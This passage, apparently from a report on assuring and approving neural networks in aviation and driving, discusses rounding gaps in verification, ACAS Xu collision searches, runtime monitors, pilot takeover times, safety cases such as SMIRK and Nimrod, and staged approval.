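A verifier usually analyses a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but the aircraft's computer has to round its results. In single precision, a common number format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot store 16,777,217. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A neuron adds up many products, so the order of the additions can affect its output. As in training, parallel processors may change that order from one run to the next.

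*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier's result can hold for a network computed with exact arithmetic but fail for the same network once it is installed. The paper also presents networks whose behaviour depends on how the computer orders or rounds its sums, and these misled every verifier tested. Ordinary rounding is unlikely to cause such a large change, but a supplier or attacker could deliberately hide harmful behaviour in a network that passes verification. This gives reviewers one more reason to ask where the network came from.

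Cordeiro and colleagues list other differences besides rounding. Before verification, developers convert the network to a standard file format, largely by hand and without proof that the result is equivalent. Later, a compiler may merge layers or choose a faster way to do a calculation. Cordeiro and colleagues also cite a study that found a 6 per cent difference in accuracy between platforms when it included camera noise and image processing, which a proof that starts from the network's input does not cover.

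Using integers removes some of these problems, because their sums come out the same in any order. Many small computers run networks with 8-bit integers. But converting a network to integers changes it, so the applicant needs a proof for the converted version. The leading verifiers are mainly designed for real numbers.

Verifying the program that the aircraft will run would be better still, but the tools are not ready. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports how eight general software verifiers performed on 912 cases. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 375, but was wrong in another 69 cases. Among the tools that gave no wrong answers, ESBMC did best, with 162 correct answers, and it ran out of time or memory on all the other cases.

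The applicant can leave a margin between the proved maximum and the limit. The small network above has a proved maximum of 1 and a limit of 1.5, so a rounding error of 0.0001 would not matter, but it would if the proved maximum were 1.49999. Close cases like this have caused problems in the competition. Earlier rules allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct.

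To choose the margin, the applicant has to know how far the two versions can differ. Fixing the compiler, the hardware and the order of the calculations helps, and may allow engineers to calculate a limit on the rounding error. If they can't, they have to run both versions on many images and compare the outputs, so the guarantee for the installed network depends partly on testing.

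## Validating the complete system and its safeguards

Most tests and proofs concern a single output of the runway network. During one landing, though, the network produces about 480 outputs, and each can influence the next. The pilot follows the guidance, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes its next image from a different place. Suppose every output is correct for its image but reaches the display two seconds late. The pilot sees "too low" and climbs, but the display still shows "too low" after the aircraft has reached the correct path. The pilot climbs too far and then descends too far, so the aircraft swings above and below the path.

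In a *closed-loop* test, the system's outputs affect its later inputs, which is impossible in a test on recorded images. Bensalem and colleagues recommend analysing the whole system as well as the network, because analysing the network alone can miss dangers that arise when the system's parts interact.

### Collisions that single decisions did not reveal

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that most of the prototype ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. So the aircraft will turn, but it may turn too late, and later advice may undo the turn.

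Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice avoids the intruder. They made the task easier by assuming that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every instruction immediately, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. The networks gave new advice once a second. Bak and Tran counted it as a collision if the two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same height.

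The researchers worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks could receive only a finite number of inputs.
2. They divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million small groups.
3. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
4. They ran the networks on those earlier situations and kept only the ones in which the advice would have led to the collision.
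5. They repeated the last two steps until no earlier situations remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range.

If no earlier situations remain, that group of collisions cannot happen. If the search gets beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path from a safe start to a collision. Rounding changes the system slightly, so the researchers replayed such paths on the original networks. If the aircraft did not collide in the replay, they searched again with a finer grid.

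Bak and Tran usually found real collisions within a minute. In one, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but it was too late. In another, the aircraft was moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle that gives the intruder's direction jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction but at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause.

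They then looked for conditions in which the system was safe. They proved that the version with rounded inputs avoided every collision when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. They found another collision between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. An applicant could install the version with rounding so that the proof applied, but a minimum speed of nearly 600 knots would exclude most unmanned aircraft.

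Random simulation was much less effective at finding these cases. When the aircraft started at the same height, the researchers found an average of 17 collisions in 1.5 million random encounters. When the aircraft started at different heights, the researchers found about one collision in 21 million encounters. Developers had originally used simulations to compare the number of collisions with and without the system. A system that prevents many collisions can do well in this comparison even if it causes a few, so reviewers should ask for a separate count of the collisions it causes.

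The results show that a complete system can fail even when its sensors are perfect and the proofs about its single decisions hold. They concern an early prototype of ACAS Xu and do not show that later versions are unsafe.

### From simulation to limited service

An applicant normally validates a complete system in stages, replacing simulated parts with real ones:

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
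|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The network and guidance software | Dangerous sequences of outputs, effects of delay, rare weather | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
| Hardware in the loop | Also the aircraft's computer | Slow processing, lost images, differences in rounding | Vibration, glare, pilots' habits |
| Supervised trials | The aircraft, camera and pilot, with a safety pilot on board | A loose camera mount, dirt on the lens, confusing displays | Rare failures, careless use |
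| Limited service | Ordinary owners at a few airfields | Misuse, poor maintenance, unexpected conditions | Very rare failures |

Each stage exposes people to more danger, so the applicant should correct the faults found at one stage before starting the next. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that the names of such stages don't specify which components are real. For example, an engineer could play recorded images into the aircraft's computer and call it a hardware-in-the-loop test, even though the guidance would not affect the next image. Reviewers should therefore ask for a list of what was real, what was simulated and what was recorded.

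The main purpose of limited service is to learn how owners behave when no engineer is watching. It can't replace the earlier tests, because 20 owners making 50 landings each would make only 1,000 landings, a third of the number needed to show that the network meets its failure budget. The applicant should state in advance which results would end the trial.

### Whether the simulator is right

Testing in a simulator can miss failures if the simulated conditions are easier than real ones, and faults in the simulator can cause failures that would never occur in flight. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. They cite evidence that the same driver-assistance system can get different results in different simulators, and that only some failures found in simulation recur on a physical vehicle. Although 94 per cent of the studies reported some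 form of measurement or validation, only 61 studies combined different kinds of measure, such as image quality and the car's behaviour.

Engineers can validate the complete simulation by recreating real approaches, which also helps them check simulated images. To validate the complete simulation, they also have to reproduce the wind and the pilot's inputs, and compare the aircraft's path and whether the landing failed. Similar failure rates are not enough. If 10 of 1,000 approaches fail in reality and a different 10 fail in the simulator, the simulator has predicted none of the real failures.

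How closely a simulation must match reality depends on its purpose, as *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) explains for simulated rain. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that combines real and virtual driving, and compares its results with those of road tests. Traffic on the platform moved in broadly the same way as on the road but oscillated more strongly, and the developers judged the differences acceptable. The same discrepancy could be unacceptable when testing a runway display that might make pilots swing above and below the flight path.

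A network can also give the same answer on real and simulated images for different reasons. It might find a real runway by its paint and a simulated one by its unnaturally sharp edges. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested three perception systems on images from ten generators. They found that neither how realistic the images looked nor whether the outputs matched reliably indicated whether a system was using the same evidence in real and synthetic images. If a network relies on different evidence in simulation, its success in simulated fog is a poor reason to expect success in real fog.

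### Monitors for inputs and outputs

A *runtime monitor* checks inputs or outputs during use and triggers a safe response if it detects a problem. An input monitor for the runway network might withdraw the guidance when an image is too dark or unlike the training images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) distinguish inputs outside the operating conditions from gaps within them. For a car sold in Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the conditions, while a rare European sign that the network never learned is a gap. Checking the car's location would help only with the Chinese sign.

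In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tried three monitors on a network that finds runways. One checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operating conditions. Another compared four properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third looked for unusual values inside the network. The table gives percentages of 2,212 synthetic images.

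| Monitors in use | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Values inside the network | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the wrong answers but rejected 41 per cent of all images. Among the images they accepted, the network was still wrong on about 18 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without monitors. These figures slightly understate the monitors' performance, because some of the rejected right answers came from images outside the operating conditions, where the system should not give guidance. The network was also small, and the researchers used a strict definition of a right answer. They still concluded that such monitors reject too many good images for use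 in safety-critical systems.

The results also varied with the type of disturbance. In the heaviest simulated fog, the image-property monitor caught nearly all the wrong answers, but it rejected 95 per cent of the images. With a moderate blur like frosted glass, the network was wrong on 39 per cent of images, and the monitor caught fewer than a sixth of these errors.

A check on a network's output can use facts that don't depend on the network. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a method that satellite navigation uses to detect faulty signals. Their network gives two coordinates for each of the runway's four corners, eight numbers in total. Software then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit these numbers, given the runway's real dimensions. Position and orientation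 have only six unknowns, so the eight numbers will usually fit badly if the network misplaces one corner.

In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No possible aircraft position could fit all four corners, so the check rejected the answer. When the researchers introduced the same error into other images, the check clearly separated the wrong answers from the normal ones.

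The check fails if the errors are consistent with one another. If the network shifts all four corners in a way that matches a runway seen from a different position, the fit can be perfect even though the guidance is wrong. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes less effective as the errors become more correlated. The check also depends on the network's estimates of its own uncertainty. If these are too small, it raises too many alarms, and if they are too large, it misses errors.

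### Why unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect

Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs rely on the network's confidence or its internal values. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither measures unfamiliarity. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat, because it has learned only what separates cats from dogs. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its internal values to detect pictures of dogs. The area under the curve was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training hadn't required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats.

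A detector's success on one kind of image also does not reliably predict its success on another. In *SABRE* (2026), several detectors that worked well on ordinary photographs did worse than chance on images of tissue, rating familiar tissue as more unusual than outliers. The applicant should therefore test the detector on unfamiliar runway images that its developers have not used.

The area under the curve summarises a detector's performance over all possible alarm thresholds, but an installed detector uses only one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) therefore also reports the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of anomalies. When anomalies are rare, even a small share can mean that most alarms are false.

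Suppose 100 of 100,000 runway images are unsuitable. A monitor catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

- True alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- False alarms: 0.01 × 99,900 = 999
- Total alarms: 1,094, of which 91 per cent are false

At 480 images per landing, 100,000 images cover about 208 landings, so a pilot would see about five alarms per landing if the alarms were spread evenly. Pilots would soon learn to ignore them. For even half the alarms to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,050 normal images.

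The system could instead wait for 12 flagged images in a row before withdrawing the guidance. This would remove most isolated false alarms, but not those that come in long bursts, and it would delay every true alarm by two seconds.

### Leaving time to recover

A correct alarm is useful only if it comes early enough. Suppose wrong guidance makes a pilot descend at 10 feet per second, starting 150 feet above the ground. The monitor takes two seconds to detect the error, and the aircraft loses another 30 feet while the pilot stops the descent. The total height lost is

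10 × (2 + pilot's response time in seconds) + 30 feet.

Starting at 150 feet, a pilot who responds in three seconds loses 80 feet and levels out at 70, while one who takes ten seconds loses 150 feet and hits the ground. To leave the slower pilot 50 feet to spare, the system would have to stop giving guidance below 200 feet. With these figures, the 100-foot lower limit in Daedalean's system would be too low.

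An aircraft that lands itself could switch to a simpler backup controller instead of relying on a pilot. The backup might only level the wings and climb, so engineers could check it by conventional methods. The system must switch while the backup can still recover from any situation that could arise before the next check. If it waits until the aircraft is already in danger, it will switch too late. The slow aircraft in Bak and Tran's example had a similar problem because the system began to act only when the intruder came within range.

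Switching early makes recovery easier but interrupts more good landings. Engineers also have to decide when the network may take over again. If it resumes control as soon as an alarm clears, the aircraft could alternate between climbing and descending.

The safe response for a factory robot may be to stop. A car can usually stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway creates another hazard. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its equivalent is to abandon the landing and climb away. Reviewers should ask whether that response is safe under all operating conditions, such as at an airfield with a hill beyond the runway.

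### The pilot as a safeguard

Applicants often rely on a person to correct the system's errors. The National Academies note that medical imaging systems commonly leave a doctor responsible for the patient's safety, but that safety-critical engineering generally expects a system to be safe without human intervention. An applicant who relies on a pilot therefore needs evidence that pilots notice errors and respond in time.

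Most measurements of takeover time come from cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews research on how long drivers take to resume control after a request. One large analysis it cites found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, some drivers typically take much longer than average, so a time limit based on the average would be too short for them.

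Drivers also need time to deal with the danger after they take control. The total time recommended in the reviewed studies ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies that allowed a comparison, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to respond, and the recommended limits left another 6 seconds. With much longer warnings, drivers may treat the request as a false alarm.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers, who were already supposed to be watching the road. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the minimum time to collision, calculated from current speeds, was lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before. The researchers estimate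 that about a quarter of these conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds.

The study shows that an applicant should measure a takeover's success by when the danger ends, which can be well after the person touches the controls. It does not show that the takeovers caused the danger, since a car closing on another will often get closer before braking takes effect.

The pilot of the light aircraft has an advantage over these drivers because the pilot is already flying. But if the display gives wrong guidance without a warning, the pilot has to notice the error unprompted, and a reliable network gives little practice at doing so. A pilot who makes 100 landings a year with a network that fails once in 1,000 landings will encounter wrong guidance about once in ten years, and the independent check will normally withdraw it.

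The applicant can use a flight simulator to measure how much pilots over-rely on the display. After many normal landings, the display gives wrong guidance without warning, and researchers record whether each pilot notices and at what height. The participants should be ordinary owners who don't know when the error will come. If 29 pilots take part and all recover, the applicant has 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of such pilots would recover. To treat the pilot as a check that misses only 1 error in 1,000, the applicant would need about 3,000 recoveries with no failures.

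*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report, recommends more work on human interaction with AI and on real-time monitoring.

### Monitoring in service

Even a frozen network can become less accurate as its surroundings change. Hodge and colleagues list causes such as blurred cameras, worn sensor mountings that increase vibration, and more rain or fog than the designers expected. The runway network might also become less accurate if an airfield changes its markings or resurfaces its runway.

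To detect such changes, the applicant can record the images, outputs, alarms and software version on each landing, and compare them with the data from the original tests. The applicant can also check the guidance against satellite positions, as in those tests. Bensalem and colleagues propose using records of this kind to estimate how likely the system is to run without failure for a further period, such as the next hour.

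Accidents should be too rare to quickly reveal a change in the failure rate. Suppose 200 aircraft make 100 landings each per year. If the network and its check just meet their budgets, these 20,000 landings should produce about 20 cases of wrong guidance a year, but only one undetected case in 50 years. If 40 cases of wrong guidance are recorded in a year, the failure rate has probably risen, even if nobody has been hurt. A fall in the number of alarms may mean that the check has stopped working, so the applicant should also examine a random sample of landings that raised no alarm.

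The applicant should also count failures separately for each runway. Ten failures spread over 200 airfields may be acceptable, but ten at one newly resurfaced runway are a reason to withdraw the guidance there immediately. Pilots should have an easy way to report guidance that looked wrong, even if they landed safely, because the system's own monitors may have missed it.

Before service begins, the applicant should decide who will examine the records, how quickly, and which results will lead to a restriction or suspension. If the remedy is to retrain the network, the authority has to consider the new version before owners install it.

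## Deciding on approval, and deciding again when the network changes

The reviewers of the runway network may end up with thousands of pages of test results, proofs and flight records. The applicant still has to explain, in the safety case, why this evidence shows that the network is safe enough. The reviewers then look for faults in the safety case, and the authority decides whether to approve the network.

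### What a safety case contains

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe safety cases in terms of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is facts that people can check, such as test results, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Applicants should also write down their assumptions and doubts. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) uses the term *rebuttal* for circumstances in which a claim would not hold, and *qualifier* for a phrase stating how probable the claim is.

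One claim about the runway network might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within its operating conditions, the network causes wrong guidance on at most 1 landing in 1,000 |
| Qualifier | With 95 per cent confidence |
| Evidence | 3,000 test landings without wrong guidance |
| Argument | A network that failed more often would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing this test |
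| Assumptions | The landings were independent, and owners will fly similar ones |
| Known doubt | Only 40 of the landings were on runways with faded paint |

The last three rows give the reviewers something to check, though applicants may be tempted to leave them out because 3,000 good landings look convincing without them. The assumptions give reviewers a reason to ask for the list of airfields. The doubt is serious, because 40 landings without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 7 per cent on runways with faded paint.

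This claim and those about the independent check and the pilot's ability to recover together support a larger claim, that pilots can safely follow the display. If the reviewers reject one of the smaller claims, they can see which larger claims lose their support.

### The stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), sets out a University of York method for building such a case during the network's development. The method has six stages, and the applicant ends each one by writing the part of the argument that stage supports.

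| Stage | What the applicant does |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements depend on the network |
| 2. Requirements | Turns them into requirements that testers can measure on the network |
| 3. Data | Specifies and collects separate data for development, internal tests and verification |
| 4. Learning | Trains the network, tests it internally and records the reasons for each choice |
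| 5. Verification | Tests the network on data that had no influence on training, or proves properties of it |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the network in the system, tests it there and plans for its errors |

In the guidance's example of moving from the first stage to the second, a self-driving car must identify pedestrians at a crossing in their correct position from 50 metres away. The network draws a box around each person it finds, so the requirement becomes that no box may be more than 10 per cent too large in any dimension. Testers can measure the boxes, but someone still has to justify the 10 per cent limit.

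If verification shows that the network fails in some conditions, the developers may have to return to an earlier stage to collect more data or reconsider the requirements.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, and mainly networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. It also assumes that the system's safety requirements are right, so the applicant has to justify them elsewhere. A team could complete all six stages even if the system's requirements were as unsuitable as those for the brakes at Warsaw.

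### SMIRK, a published safety case

Few safety cases are public, and *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins) lists this as one of the obstacles to research on them. One exception is the case for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the safety case, which follows the AMLAS methodology and was published with the code and data.

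SMIRK works as follows:

1. A radar detects an object and calculates that the car will hit it in less than four seconds.
2. A neural network examines the camera image and decides whether the object is a pedestrian.
3. A second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. If it doesn't, SMIRK ignores the object.
4. A few simple rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
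5. If the object passes every check, SMIRK brakes as hard as possible.

The operating conditions are deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 kilometres per hour on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

The researchers identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, somebody may die, but the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking, the driver has almost no chance to prevent it. The anomaly detector is meant to reduce ghost braking.

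All the images came from the simulator, which had eight human figures. The developers trained the first network on three of the figures and used two others for internal tests. Engineers from a company that had not helped to develop the network then tested it on the remaining three, using 208,884 images. The table gives their main results in per cent.

| Measure | Limit used in the test | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
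|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 metres | At least 93 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7 | 0.18 | 3.2 |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 3 | 0.13 | 2.3 |

The network alone made too many false detections. With the anomaly detector, it met all four limits but missed about 18 times as many nearby pedestrians.

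The researchers also tested the complete system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes such as cones. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes, though the car hit two of the pedestrians. Borg and colleagues concluded that their evidence was enough to show the network was safe within its operating conditions, but they warned that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

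### How a reviewer attacks the case

A reviewer can ask how each claim could be false even if all the evidence is accurate. SMIRK's case has several such weak points.

The last limit in the table does not match the written requirement, which is that 99 per cent of five-image sequences must have no more than one miss. At most 1 per cent may therefore have two or more, but the testers used a limit of 3 per cent. SMIRK's result of 2.3 per cent passes the test but fails the requirement. A reviewer can find the mismatch by comparing two pages, without knowing anything about neural networks.

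Most of the extra misses also involve one pedestrian, a construction worker who was the only man in the verification data. With the anomaly detector, misses of male pedestrians rose from 54 to 2,600, or about 4 per cent of the images of them, while misses of women rose only from 74 to 87. The detector had seen no construction workers in training, so it probably rejected him because of his unfamiliar appearance rather than his sex. Construction workers are among the people most likely to be standing in a road. The researchers listed distant children, partly hidden pedestrians and the detector's poor results at close range in their log of known errors, but not this problem.

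Those misses may be worse than they look, because SMIRK ignores an object for the rest of the encounter once the detector has rejected it, so one bad image could prevent the car from braking at all. SMIRK braked in all four system tests that involved the construction worker, but four successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53 per cent. The 208,884 images are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they show only three different pedestrian figures repeatedly.

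The two collisions counted as successes because the requirement was to start braking, not to avoid or soften a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and had slowed only to 15.99 when it hit the pedestrian. The two would have taken about a second to meet, and hard braking cuts speed by roughly 8 metres per second in that time, so a reviewer would ask why the brakes had almost no effect. The researchers found no delay between the radar's warning and the braking, but that measurement would not reveal a late warning.

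The limit of 93 per cent came from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it was workable for SMIRK, but they did not derive it from an acceptable number of deaths or injuries, a calculation that a reviewer would ask for.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. The simulator contained little except what they put there, so the network had few chances to mistake a post or an animal for a person. They gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and did not consider deliberate attacks. Their industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what. An authority could not accept that in a real application, because reviewers need to know whom to question and whether the testers were independent.

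### How reviews fail

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. Safety cases are prone to it because the applicant starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and collects support for that conclusion. Reviewers can show the same bias, especially if the safety case is long and everyone expects approval.

The best-documented warning is the loss of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no fire suppression system. The aircraft had a safety case, completed only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

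*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) summarises what went wrong with the Nimrod safety case. The Ministry of Defence paid the aircraft's original manufacturers several hundred thousand pounds to write it. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base took part, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40 per cent of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, remained unresolved.

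The Nimrod's safety case rested on an assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown safely for 30 years, as Haddon-Cave (2013) explains in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. But fuel leaks had been common since the 1970s, the aircraft was ageing, and the air force was using it more heavily than before. Applicants could make the same mistake by relying on a neural network's good record in one place to justify its use in another.

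A long safety case can also make a missing argument hard to notice. Haddon-Cave describes military safety cases that covered trivial hazards in as much detail as catastrophic ones, and diagrams of arguments that were yards long. A reviewer of the runway network should be able to find the worst hazard, and why the applicant thinks it is under control, within the first few pages. If 300 pages cover screen brightness and two cover landing short of the runway, the applicant has probably written about what was easy to test.

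The third way reviews fail is box-ticking. An auditor may confirm that a hazard log exists, has a version number and carries the right signatures, without checking whether the entries make sense. Years before the Nimrod fire, witnesses described this problem to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One former railway inspector said auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened on the ground. In SMIRK's case, a box-ticking reviewer would confirm that test results existed for every requirement and miss the limit that had changed from 1 to 3 per cent.

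Haddon-Cave recommended calling the documents "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. He also recommended keeping them short and giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major part in writing them. It also helps to give one reviewer the job of arguing for refusal. That reviewer would start from an accident, such as a landing short of the runway, and look for a way it could happen even if everything in the safety case were true.

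### Whether safety cases make systems safer

Nobody has good evidence that safety cases are worth the effort, compared with spending the same money on other safety work. Habli and colleagues found very little serious research on the question. The main earlier study relied on published literature and interviews, and reports from successful projects amount to detailed anecdotes. The admission is notable because Hawkins, who co-wrote the paper with Habli, also helped to create AMLAS.

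Direct experiments on the effects of safety cases are difficult because no company will build the same aircraft twice, once with a safety case and once without. Accidents are also too rare to compare easily. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) likewise concludes that statistically meaningful data are hard to obtain. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety methods have the same problem, so the lack of evidence is not a reason to prefer another method.

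Critics think safety cases can do harm. Sujan et al. (2016) report the criticism that poor safety case practice contributed to accidents by encouraging a tick-box approach. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson raised the problem of confirmation bias, an objection Habli and colleagues consider credible. Wilkinson reviewed Leveson's paper and replied that published data from the North Sea oil and gas industry did not support one of her criticisms, and that she gave too much weight to the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave, who saw one of the worst safety cases, still calls them invaluable when people use them properly.

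In a smaller experiment, researchers could plant faults in a safety case, such as a changed limit or a missing hazard, and count how many reviewers find. They could give other reviewers the same evidence without the structured argument and compare the results. This would show whether safety cases help people find mistakes, but not whether they prevent accidents.

### The possible decisions

An authority has more options than approval and refusal:

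| Decision | When it is suitable | Example for the runway network |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The system is too dangerous, or the applicant withholds essential evidence | The network failed on 12 of 3,000 landings |
| Ask for more | Something is missing that the applicant could supply | There were too few landings on runways with faded paint |
| Narrow the use | The evidence supports only part of the proposed use | The network works well except when it faces a low sun |
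| Approve in stages | The remaining doubts concern ordinary use, and people can catch early errors | Twenty owners use it at a few airfields first |
| Approve | The case holds for the whole proposed use | Owners may install one version with one type of camera |

An authority that asks for more tests should fix their length and the pass mark in advance, as for the original test landings.

Restricting a network's approved use works only if something enforces the restriction. The runway system can calculate the sun's position and switch itself off when the sun is low ahead. But an authority could not approve SMIRK only for roads without construction workers, because neither the car nor its driver can determine in advance whether any will be there.

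Whatever it decides, the authority should record its reasons and any remaining doubts. When the applicant returns with a new version, the next reviewers can start with those doubts.

### What the first stages can show

An authority can limit a system to a narrow use and approve it in stages. Suppose it allows an AI system to issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after the system makes them. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

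In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it, but in the second, the patient may already have started treatment by the time the physician corrects a mistake. The authority therefore needs to know what the results from the first 100 patients can show. The table assumes that errors are independent and that the physician recognises every one.

| True error rate | Chance of at least one error in 100 patients | Chance of at least one error in 500 patients |
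|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99 per cent | Almost 100 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 63 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 per cent | 5 per cent |

The first stage is long enough to expose a system that makes frequent mistakes. But a system that errs on average once in 100 patients has a 37 per cent chance of reaching the second stage without an error. If the physician finds no errors in 100 patients, the authority can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. After 500 patients without an error, that limit falls to 0.6 per cent.

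That may be good enough for acne creams, where most mistakes would cause irritation or leave the acne untreated, but it would not be enough for the runway network, whose limit is 1 failure in 1,000 landings.

Rare groups of patients are a bigger problem. Suppose 1 patient in 50 is pregnant or has another condition that rules out one of the treatments. The first 500 patients would include about ten of them. Even if the system decided correctly for all ten, its error rate in that group could still be 26 per cent. Before the pilot, the applicant could test the system on several hundred invented patients with these conditions, which would cost little and endanger nobody.

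The figures also depend on how carefully the physician checks. A physician who has approved 80 sensible prescriptions in a row may only glance at the next one. An authority could measure how carefully physicians check by mixing in a few deliberately wrong prescriptions that cannot reach a pharmacy.

The weekly sample can catch a later decline, but a small sample will catch it slowly. If the physician checks 20 patients a week and the error rate has risen to 1 in 100, it takes about 15 weeks to reach a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one error.

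The authority should decide beforehand how many errors, and of what kind, would stop the system from moving to the next stage, because reaching a set number of patients is not enough. If the applicant changes the system after 300 patients, the results from those patients are evidence about the old version.

### Why retraining reopens the decision

Suppose the authority has approved the runway network, and a year later the applicant retrains it with images of newly resurfaced runways. The applicant runs both versions on the same recorded landings and reports that they agree on 99.9 per cent of them. This level of agreement does not justify accepting the new version without another review.

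Say that the versions disagree on a landing if one causes wrong guidance and the other does not. Whenever the new version fails, either the old one fails too or the two disagree. Therefore

P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(the versions disagree).

If the old version fails on 0.1 per cent of landings, which is its whole budget, and the versions disagree on another 0.1 per cent, the new version could fail on up to 0.2 per cent. That is twice the budget. This is the worst case, in which every disagreement is a new failure. The new version might equally have corrected old failures without causing any. The exact relation is

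new failure rate = old failure rate + share of landings where only the new version fails − share where only the old one fails.

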